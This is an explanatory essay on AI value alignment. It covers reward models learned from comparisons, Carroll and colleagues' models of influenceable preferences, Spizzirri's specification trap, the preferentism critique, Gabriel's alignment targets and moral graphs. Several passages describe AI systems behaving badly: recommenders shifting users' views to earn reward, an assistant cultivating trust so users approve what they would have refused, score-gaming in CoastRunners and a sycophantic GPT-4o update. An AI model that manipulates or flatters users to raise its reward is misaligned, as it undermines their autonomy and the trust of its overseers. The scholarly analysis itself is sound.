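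Suppose answer A explains the grant and answer B covers something else. For 40 per cent of users, A is worth 10 and B is worth nothing. For the other 60 per cent, B is worth 1 and A is worth nothing. If everyone picks the answer that is better for them, B wins 60 per cent of the comparisons, and the Bradley–Terry model gives B a reward about 0.41 higher than A's, which is log(0.6/0.4). But A's average utility is 0.4 × 10 = 4, while B's is 0.6 × 1 = 0.6.

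More comparisons wouldn't help. If A were worth only 1 to the poorer students, they would make the same choices, but B would be better on average, by 0.6 to 0.4. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons alone, however many it has. Comparisons give the right ranking if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every option, but here it affects the two answers very differently.

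The averages of 4 and 0.6 are meaningful only if one student's 10 and another's 1 are on the same scale. Von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities don't provide a common scale, since each person's unit is arbitrary. If a designer rescaled every student's utilities to run from 0 to 1, A would average 0.4 and B 0.6, which agrees with the comparisons. To call A the better answer, the designer has to judge that missing the grant matters far more to a poor student than reading about it matters to a rich one. Most people would accept that judgement, but it depends on knowing something about the students' lives. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that a system serving whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

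When there are more than two answers, pooling annotators' preferences can rank one answer first even though most annotators prefer another. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if annotators compare every pair equally often, the reward model ranks answers by the average share of comparisons each one wins. Voting theorists call this rule the Borda count. Suppose 60 per cent of annotators rank three answers X, Y, Z, and 40 per cent rank them Y, Z, X. X wins 60 per cent of its comparisons. Y wins 40 per cent of its comparisons against X and all of those against Z, so it ranks first with an average of 70 per cent.

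X would have won without Z, which everybody ranks below Y. Z therefore acts as a decoy, though nobody's own ranking has changed. The majority of annotators could also make X win by falsely claiming to prefer Z to Y, which would lower Y's average to 40 per cent.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose giving each answer a distribution of possible scores instead of a single score, so that a wide spread reveals hidden context. They tested this on comparisons in which annotators had judged some pairs by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. An ordinary reward model preferred the harmful answer for 25 per cent of prompts designed to trick chatbots. A model that scored each answer by the bottom of its distribution did so for only 13 per cent, and was nearly as good at recognising helpful answers. The improvement came from using the bottom of the distribution, since the same model's rate was 32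 per cent when it used the average score. This method would not help choose between the two answers about university, because each is worth nothing to somebody.

### Which self should count?

A booking site can adjust to a customer's slowly changing taste in holidays. Change causes more trouble when a decision affects a person's earlier and later selves and they disagree about it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order her fast food.

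The philosopher Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, treats a person's past, present and future selves much like the members of a group and takes a weighted average of their utilities. Suppose the meal is worth 4 to Alice tonight, −3 to the Alice who gave the original instruction and −3 to the Alice who will wake up tomorrow. With equal weights the total is −2, so the assistant should refuse. If tonight's self counts double, the total is 2 and it should order the meal. The answer depends on the weights, and Alice's selves may disagree about those too. Like the average across students, the method also needs a common scale for the different selves.

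Deprivation raises a different doubt about whose preferences to serve. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster discussed people who stop wanting what they can't have, like the fox in the fable that decides the grapes it can't reach are sour. Philosophers call the resulting preferences adaptive. A woman whose family never let her go to school may sincerely say that education isn't for people like her. An assistant that learned from her choices and statements would conclude that she placed little value on education, and might never mention a nearby evening class.

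Designers could try to serve the preferences that the woman without schooling would have had with better opportunities, but they would then be overruling her stated preferences in favour of hypothetical ones. People can also adapt well, as when a dancer injures her back and comes to love teaching. Donald Bruckner, who defends many adaptive preferences as rational, proposes asking whether the person herself endorses the preference. This test would respect the dancer's love of teaching, but it is less helpful for the woman without schooling, because deprivation may also have shaped what she is willing to endorse.

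### Eight definitions of alignment and their faults

Carroll and colleagues, including Russell and Dragan, extend the Markov decision process to people whose reward functions change. Their model, the dynamic-reward MDP, adds a set of cognitive states, each with its own reward function. A cognitive state includes whatever affects a person's evaluations, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The machine's actions can change the person's cognitive state as well as the world. Carroll and colleagues assume that the machine knows all the reward functions and how its actions affect them, so the remaining difficulties aren't caused by the machine lacking this information.

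In one example, a recommender can show Bob a conspiracy video each day or leave him alone. Each video is worth −100 to Bob at first, but watching one turns him into a conspiracy theorist, to whom each further video is worth 100. If the recommender then leaves him alone, he returns to his original views. Suppose being left alone is worth 0 to him either way. Three days of videos are worth −300 by his original standards, 300 by his new ones, and −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 if each day is judged by his standards on that day. Carroll and colleagues call such a case normatively ambiguous because no policy is best under every reward function the person might come to have.

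Adding Bob's views to the state doesn't solve this problem, although adding the promise solved the earlier one. It would give each day the value that Bob places on it that day, which is only one of the competing answers. The numbers also can't determine whether Bob's earlier or later views are right. If the videos were instead physiotherapy sessions that a patient hated at first and later valued, the same numbers would describe an influence that most people would welcome.

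Carroll and colleagues compare eight definitions of what an aligned machine should do for a person who can change:

| Definition | What the machine aims for | Main fault |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The highest total when she judges each moment as she is then | It pays to turn her into someone easier to please |
| Final reward | The best course of events by her standards at the end | Any influence that ends in approval counts as a success |
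| Initial reward | The best course of events by her standards at the start | It can lock in views she would have outgrown |
| Natural-shifts reward | The best course of events by the standards she would have had at each moment without the machine | It gives up on helping her improve on those standards, and can still cause unwanted influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time reward, but only if her views develop as they would have without the machine | It may leave the machine with almost nothing to do |
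| Myopic reward | The highest reward at the next step | It ignores later harm and makes the machine less capable |
| Privileged reward | The best course of events by one set of standards that designers consider correct | Designers have to decide which standards are correct |
| ParetoUD | An outcome at least as good as inaction by all her possible standards, with no further gain by one of them except at a cost by another | Inaction may be the only policy that qualifies |

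A machine that maximizes initial reward can still change people for the worse, even though it seems to have no incentive to tamper with them, since it can't raise its score by changing the standards. Carroll and colleagues show this with a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Their Derek wants above all to be a poet, but would hate the life if he had it. A machine that served his initial ambition would encourage him to become a poet and keep him at it, even though every further day would be worth −10 to him. Similarly, if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when designers first collect his feedback, the machine will work to keep him one. Collecting fresh feedback later may not help, because he will ask for more videos.

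Limiting how far ahead a machine plans doesn't reliably prevent unwanted influence either. Clickbait brings a quick reward but later erodes users' trust in the site, so a machine that considers only the next step will choose it. A machine that plans further ahead can account for that harm, but it can also gain from slower influence. Suppose a user gets 2 units of reward a day from an app. The machine could spend ten days changing his tastes, during which he would get nothing, and then he would get 3 a day. Changing him yields more total reward only if the machine plans more than 30 days ahead. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for simple cases where there are two reward functions and the change can't be reversed. If influence leads to a higher average reward in the long run, a machine that maximises real-time reward will influence the person once it plans far enough ahead.

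ParetoUD, their own proposal, would let a machine remind Bob about a dental appointment that he wants to keep whatever his views, but not show him the videos. Its drawback is that it rules out any change that one of his possible selves would regret, including the physiotherapy.

The comparison with inaction is also hard to make in practice, since nobody knows what Bob would have believed if the recommender had never existed. And in the model, people can't directly value how their minds change. Alice might be glad if a good argument changed her mind and angry if flattery did, even if she ended up with the same opinion. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge both limitations. They remain cautiously optimistic because people manage to help friends with changing preferences, even without a complete theory of how to do it.

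### Are real systems changing what people want?

The examples of Bob and Derek prove that failures are possible but don't show that they are common. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders trained on clicks roughly maximise real-time reward, and that RLHF resembles maximising final reward because annotators judge an answer after it has had a chance to flatter or mislead them. To find out whether such systems change people's preferences, researchers have to rule out the possibility that the systems are only getting better at exploiting existing weaknesses.

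*The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) simulates how a recommender can exploit users without changing their preferences. The recommender picks one of 1,000 videos a day and scores a point if the user watches to the end. Users are more likely to finish a video if it suits their tastes or exploits their weaknesses, such as a susceptibility to cliffhangers. A recommender with information on both got users to finish about 77 per cent of its videos, but they would have been better off doing something else. One that picked the videos users would enjoy most left them better off, although they finished only about 46 per cent. More viewing is therefore poor evidence that a recommender has changed anyone's tastes.

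Field experiments can measure such changes directly. In a 2025 study, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues moved hostile political posts up or down in the feeds of more than 1,200 users of the social network X for ten days. Users' feelings towards the opposing party cooled by about 2 points on a 100-point scale when the posts were moved up, and warmed by about as much when they were moved down. A ranking algorithm can evidently shift political attitudes, at least slightly and for a short time. But the researchers chose which way to move the posts, so the study doesn't show that an algorithm trained to maximise clicks would shift attitudes too.

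There is also evidence that feedback can train a chatbot to flatter. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o excessively agreeable, and said it had given too much weight to short-term user feedback. This fits Carroll and colleagues' account of RLHF, but it is evidence about the chatbot's behaviour, and the users' preferences may not have changed.

### The specification trap

*The Specification Trap*, a preprint by a single author, Austin Spizzirri, argues that no fixed representation of human values can keep a highly capable machine aligned. The argument has three premises:

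1. Facts about what people choose can't establish what a machine ought to value.
2. Human values are plural and often incommensurable, so no consistent formal object can represent them completely.
3. Any fixed encoding of values will misfit situations that the machine's own use brings about.

The first two premises restate Hume's gap and Berlin's pluralism. To illustrate the third, Spizzirri imagines designers who train an assistant to obtain people's consent, by which they mean explicit approval. Over time, the assistant builds rapport with its users, because trusting users are easier to assist, and they begin to approve things they would once have refused. The users still give their approval, but it is no longer clear that they consent in the sense that made consent worth requiring, and collecting more approvals wouldn't reveal the problem.

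Spizzirri then argues that the usual remedy for each difficulty runs into another of the difficulties. Richer data about behaviour might narrow the gap between "is" and "ought", but if values are plural, the data will contain conflicts that data can't resolve. Designers can keep several objectives instead of one, but the meaning of those objectives shifts as the machine changes the world. Designers can also gather new data as the world changes, but people will still express their judgements in the old concepts.

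The conclusion applies only to what Spizzirri calls closed specifications, which have stopped updating in response to the activity they govern. These may be good enough for a tool with a narrow task and human supervision, but the danger grows as machines become more capable and autonomous. Regular retraining reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because the machine still pursues a fixed target between updates.

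Spizzirri doesn't claim to prove that every closed specification must fail. The third premise is the least secure, because examples of definitions that go out of date don't show that all definitions must. Designers could have defined consent as approval that users would still give if they knew how the assistant had won their trust. Spizzirri cites experiments from 2025 in which AI models misbehaved more often when they had tools and could act independently. Those results are compatible with the argument but don't test it, since the experiments included no system with an open specification for comparison.

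### Does a machine that keeps learning escape?

An assistance game seems to avoid the trap because the machine can keep learning what a person wants for as long as they interact. Its defenders can say that the machine has no fixed target, only probabilities that it can update after each request or complaint. Russell defines preferences as rankings of complete futures, including futures in which assistants cultivate their users' trust. Designers therefore don't need to foresee the problem with consent, because the machine can learn from users' objections that they care about how it won their approval.

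Spizzirri answers that assistance games reduce closure but don't end it. The machine is uncertain about which utility function a person has, but it always assumes that she has one. Designers also choose the possible states, actions and reward parameters in advance. If none of those parameters distinguishes approval that the assistant has cultivated from other approval, the machine can't learn the difference from complaints. It will treat them as noise, much as the shop's machine attributed every veto to human error once it had ruled out bad orders.

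This objection applies to a machine whose list of hypotheses leaves out something important, and designers can't be sure that theirs is complete. They can extend the list when people's behaviour no longer fits any hypothesis on it, but then the specification stays open because of the designers' revisions rather than the game itself.

Continued learning doesn't solve Bob's problem either. The standard assistance game assumes that the person's reward parameter stays the same, and the guarantees that Ananthakrishnan and colleagues proved for changing parameters exclude changes that the machine causes. Once the machine can influence Bob, designers who want it to maximise his reward must also specify at what point in time his preferences should count. If they choose whatever he currently prefers, a machine that learns faster will act on his new views sooner.

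Spizzirri favours an open specification, which would go further by letting a machine revise its concepts as well as its estimates through continuing contact with people. The preprint acknowledges that such a machine's values might drift away from human ones or be manipulated, and that people might struggle to notice. The assistant that cultivated its users' trust could, for instance, come to a new understanding of consent that suited it better, and its users might by then trust it enough to agree.

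## Whether preferences are the right stand-in for values

Much of the case against preference models depends on a distinction philosophers draw between thick and thin evaluative concepts. A thick concept both describes and evaluates. Honesty and cruelty are standard examples, and consent works the same way. Saying that a user consented, and didn't merely approve, means that she agreed with some idea of what was at stake and that her agreement carries moral weight. "Better" and "preferred" are thin concepts because they rank things without describing them.

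### Four theses about preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues break the preferentist approach down into four theses. In paraphrase:

1. People act, at least roughly, so as to satisfy their preferences as fully as possible, and a utility or reward function can represent those preferences.
2. To be rational is to maximise expected utility, and designers should build and analyse AI systems by that standard.
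3. To be aligned with one person, a machine should satisfy that person's preferences as fully as possible.
4. To be aligned with several people, it should do the same for their combined preferences.

Most alignment methods assume at least two of these, but a researcher can reject some and keep the others. For example, RLHF developers need a reward function that fits their annotators' comparisons, but they don't have to believe that a rational person maximises expected utility.

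Zhi-Xuan and colleagues challenge the thesis about human behaviour with evidence that people make systematic errors, leave some options unranked and construct preferences on the spot. Their most fundamental objection to expected utility theory is that it doesn't distinguish acceptable preferences from unacceptable ones. For example, it can help a forger divide his time between banknotes and passports, but it gives him no reason to stop forging. They present many arguments briefly and don't claim that any single one is decisive.

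### The argument from reasons

Their central argument concerns what a preference leaves out:

1. A preference records that one option ranks above another, but not why.
2. People rank options for reasons, and most of those reasons involve thick concepts.
3. To extend a person's judgements to new cases in a way she would endorse, a system needs to know her reasons.
4. A system that represents only her preferences is therefore unlikely to extend her judgements as she would.

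The first premise is true by definition, whether a preference is a tendency to choose, a liking or an overall judgement. The second premise is plausible for the choices people care about most, but it has exceptions, since someone may prefer coffee to tea and have nothing more to say about it. The third premise needs testing.

Suppose two engineers decline the same job at a factory that fills artillery shells, Maya because she fears an explosion and Ines because she refuses to help make weapons. An observer who records only that each woman preferred her present job has the same data on both. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point about people who put their careers before their relationships, a choice that looks the same whether it comes from ambition or from social pressure.

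A recruitment program now has two more vacancies, a desk job at the arms company's head office and an underground job with a mine rescue service. Maya would take the desk job and Ines would join the rescue service, but the program can't determine from its data which vacancy to send to whom.

A defender of preference models can solve this with a utility function. Say that each new job pays enough to be worth 3 more than the women's present jobs. Danger subtracts 5 for Maya only, and weapons subtract 5 for Ines only. The shell factory is then worth −2 to both, so both decline it. The desk job is worth 3 to Maya and −2 to Ines, and the rescue job is worth −2 to Maya and 3 to Ines. If the program offers both women the desk job, only Maya will accept, which will reveal the difference between them. So far, the example shows only that one choice is too little evidence, which is the familiar ambiguity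 of inverse reinforcement learning.

But the solution works only because the designer thought of "weapons" as a feature of jobs. Suppose the next vacancy is with a firm whose gyroscopes go into both air ambulances and missiles, or with a landmine-clearing charity that needs people who know how to build mines. Ines objects to being complicit in killing, and whether a job would make her complicit depends on what her work would contribute, what she could foresee and what would happen without her. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of a research paper's novelty, which nobody can judge from the text alone because it depends on how the paper compares with everything already known in its field.

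The defender can answer that a feature may be the output of any program, however complicated. Modern reward models already work somewhat like this. They are built on language models, which, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge, seem to have learned how people use many evaluative words. A reward model's single number may therefore rest on a good deal of thick understanding. But the number comes without reasons, so a designer who sees a low score for the gyroscope job can't tell whether the missiles or the commute lowered it.

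Reasons also affect what counts as help. Maya might be grateful to see the factory's safety record, and might wish she were braver. Ines would be insulted if the program kept trying to change her mind. Their rankings of jobs contain none of this. The argument therefore shows that a machine needs to know more than how people ranked the options they have faced, but a defender of preferences can still say that the ranking should have covered more options.

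### Preferences over whole futures

Russell defines preferences over complete futures, which makes the ranking as comprehensive as possible. If Ines has such preferences, they cover futures in which she clears landmines, in which a good argument changes her mind, and in which a program wears her down with daily messages. She would rank being persuaded by the argument above being worn down by the messages. Her ranking also reflects her ideals and her wishes about how to deliberate, such as sleeping on any decision about work. Two people who make the same choice for different reasons will rank some pair of futures differently, so their rankings can reflect differences that the choice hides.

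Carroll, who also co-wrote the critique of preferentism, accepts a version of this in a paper with colleagues. They say that reward functions can encode any behaviour a designer might want if the rewards can depend on the past, but may not be the best way to encode norms.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that this flexibility makes preferences even harder to infer, because a utility function over whole sequences can fit any behaviour by valuing exactly what the person did. The full ranking is also too large for a machine to store. Thirty yes-or-no facts about the future are enough to distinguish more than a billion futures, which form more than 500 quadrillion pairs. The machine therefore needs a compact rule that generates the comparisons. For Ines, the obvious candidate is a rule that mentions complicity.

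Even a short utility function may be impractical to use. A person might prefer a road network that lets a delivery driver visit every town without travelling more than a certain total distance. To check whether a large network meets that condition, a computer may have to solve a version of the travelling salesman problem, which no known method always solves quickly.

Defenders can accept that machines need to model reasons and still hold that preferences are the target. On their view, complicity is a hidden variable that helps a machine predict how Ines would rank futures. The critics think the machine should respect her objection to complicity itself and treat her rankings as evidence of it. The two views would often lead to the same design, but they would lead to different ones when her rankings and her reasons conflict, for instance if she ranks the gyroscope job highly because she has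 never asked where the gyroscopes go.

A second, less philosophical defence of preference models is that a simplified model may be good enough for a limited task. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues agree. When people buy groceries, plan a trip or want help with maths homework, they are usually willing to trade quality against price or comfort against time, and a reward function can represent those trades.

The difficulty returns when one assistant works across many tasks. If an assistant earns a reward of 5 for each shopping request it completes and 2 for each maths problem, and maximises the total, it has an incentive to steer a pupil from her maths homework to shopping. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest an assistant that ranks all outcomes within any given sequence of tasks but does not rank outcomes across different sequences. It would try to do well at whatever the pupil asked for and have no preference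 about which task she chose. They admit it is unclear how to build such a system at scale.

### What should a machine serve?

A perfect model of someone's preferences would still leave open whether a machine should satisfy them. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, separates six goals that people often run together. Suppose a man asks an assistant for the cheapest flight to his brother's wedding:

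| Goal | What the assistant follows | What it might do |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What he literally says | Book the cheapest flight, which lands after the ceremony |
| Expressed intentions | What he means | Book the cheapest flight that arrives in time |
| Revealed preferences | What his behaviour suggests he prefers | Book the airline he always picks, which serves free wine |
| Informed preferences | What he would want if he were rational and informed | Book a flight a day earlier, because a strike is likely |
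| Interests | What is objectively best for him | Avoid the airline with free wine, because he has a drink problem |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, as he or his society defines it | Refuse to claim a discount meant for bereaved passengers |

Gabriel finds a fault in each of the first five. A machine that follows instructions literally may do what someone said but not what they wanted. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an agent trained to maximise its score went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. A machine that follows people's intentions avoids this, but people can intend harm. Revealed preferences include addictions and malice, and they adapt to deprivation. They also give little information about rare situations such as emergencies, where mistakes may matter most.

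Informed preferences correct for ignorance and bad reasoning but not for bad aims, since, as Hume argued, a well-informed and perfectly logical person can want anything. Designers also have to decide which influences to correct for, such as addiction, and Edelman and colleagues point out that this requires a view of what is good for people. An account of people's interests supplies such a view, but it might be in someone's interest to do something wrong, such as steal a ticket.

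Gabriel therefore turns to values, expressed as principles that can combine the other goals. For instance, a machine could follow the user's directions unless doing so would harm someone else. The open questions are which principles to adopt and who should choose them. Gabriel thinks the main task is to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs can endorse, rather than to discover the true moral theory.

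*The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) lists Russell among those who want to align machines with human preferences. Russell means preferences over whole futures, which are much closer to Gabriel's informed preferences than to revealed ones, and which can include the man's moral objection to false claims of bereavement. Several of Gabriel's criticisms therefore don't apply to Russell's view, but the one about malice does. Russell suggests that machines give sadism and envy no weight, which is a moral judgement about which preferences should count. That judgement can't come from the preferences themselves, because they include the sadist's.

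### What alignment papers assume

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports an emerging consensus that revealed preferences aren't enough for alignment, although developers still rely heavily on preference data. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) tried to measure what researchers assume. They started from four highly cited papers about training models on human feedback, gathered 576 papers that cite them, and kept the 94 that dealt with value alignment more than in passing. At least two reviewers read each paper and answered a set of questions about it.

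Smart and colleagues found that 79 per cent of the papers neither defined nor described values. Preferences stood in for values in 82 per cent, while 9 per cent based values on principles. Utility maximisation was used, explicitly or implicitly, in 87 per cent, and 91 per cent didn't say whose values they meant. Smart and colleagues conclude that the field has adopted a theory of value from economics, mostly without arguing for it.

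The sample limits how widely this conclusion applies. All four starting papers are about learning from human feedback, and three are about language-model assistants. RLHF is designed to maximise a learned reward, so it isn't surprising that most of the papers use utility maximisation, as Smart and colleagues acknowledge. The sample also excludes papers on assistance games or machine ethics that cite none of the four.

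Some of the answers are also more reliable than others. The annotators agreed about 86 per cent of the time on whether a paper treats values as preferences or principles, 84 per cent on utility maximisation and 75 per cent on whether it defines values. They agreed only 53 per cent of the time on whether its account of values is thin or thick, so the finding that 66 per cent of the papers give thin accounts and 3 per cent give thick ones is weak. Smart and colleagues put overall agreement at around 85 per cent, but their rates for individual questions average about 70.

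The 82 per cent may partly reflect researchers' choice of words. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that RLHF researchers often misdescribe their own method. Annotators usually judge which answer is more helpful, truthful or harmless, not which one they would personally enjoy. Someone who loves cruel jokes can still mark one as harmful. If they are right, developers are using comparisons to teach a model the standards for a good assistant, though they describe this as learning preferences. It would still be worrying that so few researchers define those standards.

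### Evaluate, commensurate, decide

The critics' alternatives try to represent the reasons directly. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose a three-stage model of human decisions. First, a person evaluates the options, using a separate procedure for each value that matters to her. Next, she commensurates the results, meaning that she combines them into one ordering as far as she can. How she combines them may depend on the situation, and she may leave some options unranked. Finally, she uses that ordering to decide what to do.

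Suppose the shell factory pays £20,000 a year more than the women earn now, and Maya rates its danger at 8 out of 10. She wants an extra £5,000 a year for each point of danger, or £40,000 in all, so she declines. Ines rules out any job that would make her complicit in killing, so she declines without considering the salary. The model explains both refusals and predicts how each woman would respond to a better offer. Maya would accept if the company raised the extra pay to £45,000, or if it kept the extra pay at £20,000 but moved her to a building with a danger of 3, where she would want only £15,000. Ines would decline both offers.

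This is clearly better than a record of two identical refusals. But if commensuration produces a complete and consistent ordering, as it does for Maya here, a utility function can predict the same choices. The three stages also explain those choices, which should help when the next job is unlike the last.

The explanation is also harder to infer. An observer has to work out how a person evaluates each option, how she combines the evaluations and how reliably she acts on the result. Maya might see great danger in the factory and care about it moderately, or see moderate danger and care about it a great deal. Because more explanations fit the same choice, it is harder to separate what people want from their mistakes by watching them choose. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues concede that decisions alone may contain too little information, and suggest combining the model with what language models have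 learned about the meanings of evaluative words. They have not tested the proposal in an experiment, and it is harder to test than a reward model, which researchers can score by how often it predicts an annotator's choice.

### Thick models of value

Edelman and colleagues propose a broader family of alternatives, which they call thick models of value. Their many co-authors include Zhi-Xuan, Gabriel and the inventors of the moral graph, so the paper is better read as a joint programme than as independent support for any of their individual proposals.

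Some critics who reject preferences as a stand-in for values also reject the newer practice of writing values as plain text. Suppose a developer instructs a model to be helpful, and a student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam. The model could reasonably give the answers, refuse so that the student learns, or explain the ideas without solving the problems. The instruction doesn't specify how helpfulness relates to learning or honesty, so the model may interpret it differently each time.

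A thick model is supposed to distinguish values from cravings and social pressure, to represent values that people hold together, and to carry over to new situations. Edelman and colleagues describe four ways to give it the necessary structure:

- Restrict what can count as a value. For example, a model could exclude anything that is only a means to something else, as wealth often is.
- Tie values and norms to practice. A rule would count as a norm only if a community really treated it as one.
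- Check what a value does for people. Honesty would pass because it is useful to many people in many situations.
- Require improvement. A new value would have to correct an error in an old one, or show how to balance two that conflict. Respect for the listener, for instance, might explain when honesty should come before tact.

An assistant with such a model would try to find out whether a user interested in healthy living cared about a long life or about enjoying a run in the park, rather than treating her interest as a number to maximise.

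Edelman and colleagues compare these restrictions to a grammar, which limits the form of sentences without dictating what anyone says. The comparison slightly understates what the restrictions do. A rule that excludes slogans, or aims that are merely means, also excludes some things that people sincerely say they value, and somebody has to decide which exclusions are justified. Such a rule may be a reasonable way to filter out addiction and propaganda, but it isn't neutral. Edelman and colleagues describe the approach as still mostly theoretical, with few implementations.

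### Moral graphs

The moral graph is the most concrete of these proposals. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, define values as what a person attends to when making a choice, leaving out whatever is merely useful for making it. Someone picking a restaurant to catch up with an old friend will check that it is open and that it is quiet enough for a real conversation, but only the second check expresses something she values.

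In one method for eliciting values, a chatbot interviews each participant about a difficult situation and asks what they would pay attention to in it. The chatbot then writes a values card with a title, a short summary and a list of what to look for. The word "honesty" can lead to several cards. One person attends to how strong the evidence for a claim is, another to how a listener might misunderstand her, and a third to whether her words feel true to who she is.

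Participants then compare pairs of cards for a given situation and judge whether one value is wiser than the other. Roughly, a value is wiser if somebody who had learned to choose by it would no longer need the other, because it captures what was important about the other or balances it against something else. Each such judgement links two cards for that situation, and the links form the graph. A developer could then train a model to follow the values that people judged wisest for each situation.

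Klingefjord and colleagues tried this with a representative sample of 500 Americans and three deliberately divisive questions, including how a chatbot should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. Of the participants, 89.1 per cent felt the process represented them well, and 89 per cent thought the final graph was fair, even if their own value wasn't judged the wisest. Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had themselves sought advice about abortion, often ranked highest, although nobody had labelled these people as experts.

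These results are an encouraging sign that people will accept the process. They don't show that a model trained on the graph would behave better, because Klingefjord and colleagues left the training for later work.

Another doubt is that the chatbot may influence the values it records in the interviews. In their criticism of plain text, Edelman and colleagues warn that after a long conversation with an AI system, it is hard to separate what a user would have said unprompted from suggestions she merely accepted. The same could happen when a chatbot writes someone's values card and asks whether she agrees with it. Edelman and colleagues report that people who first said the girl shouldn't have an abortion because of the Bible came, on reflection, to focus on things like whether she could talk to mentors with more life experience. Those people may have cared about such things all along, but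 a believer who thinks scripture settles the matter could say that the interview had replaced her value with a milder one.

Maya's case shows a different limit, which is that values can't replace preferences altogether. Ines could easily produce a card about whether her work helps people to kill. Maya's wish to avoid being blown up might not qualify as a value in this sense, yet a recruitment program that ignored it would send her down a mine.

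The graph also consists of comparisons between two options, so a defender of preference models could fairly describe it as preference learning in which people compare reasons instead of answers. That description doesn't diminish the method, and it suggests that the disagreement is partly about what people should compare.

### Norms for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think each system should follow norms that suit its role rather than try to satisfy all of a person's preferences, however well it models them. A self-driving car should obey the rules of the road, and a general-purpose assistant should live up to the ideal of a good assistant. They suggest that such an assistant would admit what it doesn't know about the user and wouldn't claim to know the best option when the user faces a hard choice. It would let the user's values develop without manipulating them, and it might refuse to harm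 other people.

Under these norms, the recruitment program would ask Maya and Ines why they had declined. It could show Maya the factory's accident record. It would stop sending Ines jobs at arms companies, and it wouldn't try to weaken her principles just because the vacancy was hard to fill. The program wouldn't need to score how good each woman's life would be in every possible future, and its designers could test it much as an agency reviews a human recruiter.

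The program would still have to learn that Maya wants a safe job with good pay. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge this, and still treat preferences as information an assistant needs to do its job well. Their proposal is weaker where people disagree about the role. Some patients think a good health assistant should nag them about their weight, and others would switch it off. The role itself can also be bad. A secret police force has clear standards for a good informer, and an AI system could meet them without being aligned with the people it informed on.

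A defender of preferences can also ask why an assistant should follow these norms if not because people, on reflection, would prefer it to. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that someone who cares only about consequences might be able to justify similar rules, but they object to the idea that the rules must be based on a single ranking of all consequences. Designers on both sides could build the same recruitment program, but they would disagree about how to revise it when the norms failed.

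### More than one person

Norms that affect many people need a justification that more than one person can accept. Preferentists propose to meet this need by combining everyone's preferences. In a multi-principal assistance game, for example, one machine serves several people, each with their own reward function.

The best-known argument for combining preferences is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Suppose that every person's preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, that the machine's do too, and that everyone has the same beliefs about what is likely. Suppose also that whenever everybody prefers one option to another, so does the machine. The machine's utility function must then be a weighted sum of theirs:

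U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Suppose two flatmates share a heating system. A warm flat is worth 10 to the first and 0 to the second, a cool flat is worth 0 to the first and 10 to the second, and a mild flat is worth 6 to both. If each flatmate's weight is 0.5, the machine should keep the flat mild, which scores 6, while warm and cool score 5 each. If the first flatmate's weight is 0.7 and the second's is 0.3, the machine should keep the flat warm, which scores 7, while mild still scores 6. Harsanyi argued separately for equal weights, because someone who didn't know which person they would be should treat each as equally likely. But equal weights mean little unless the flatmates' utilities are on a common scale.

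Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour a contractualist approach, in which the people affected by a system negotiate the norms it follows. On one version of this view, a norm is justified if nobody could reasonably reject it. Suppose a company asks users whether they would enjoy a model that writes copyrighted stories, and most say yes. Adding up their answers would favour the model. A contractualist would also ask the stories' writers, and might give them a veto.

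One practical advantage is that no company or government has to build a machine that weighs everyone's interests impartially. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think none has an incentive to build one, and that the calculation would be intractable anyway. People may also agree on some rules even if they could never agree on how to rank every outcome. Where they can't agree, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that machines follow the norms people would accept in a fair negotiation, or that people run separate systems if these do little harm to others.

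Much depends here on what "fair" means. What people accept in a negotiation depends on what happens if it fails, so a flatmate who owns the boiler can hold out for a warm flat. Contractualists therefore need an account of a fair starting point or of a reasonable objection, and they disagree about which account is right.

Contractualists also have to say how much the number of people affected matters. Suppose that free copying is worth 1 to each of 1,000 readers and costs an author 500. Copying then produces a net gain of 500. If contractualists compare objections one person at a time, the author's loss of 500 outweighs any single reader's loss of 1, and many people would side with the author. But the same method would protect the author from a loss of 500 even if a million readers each had to lose 400, which is much harder to accept.
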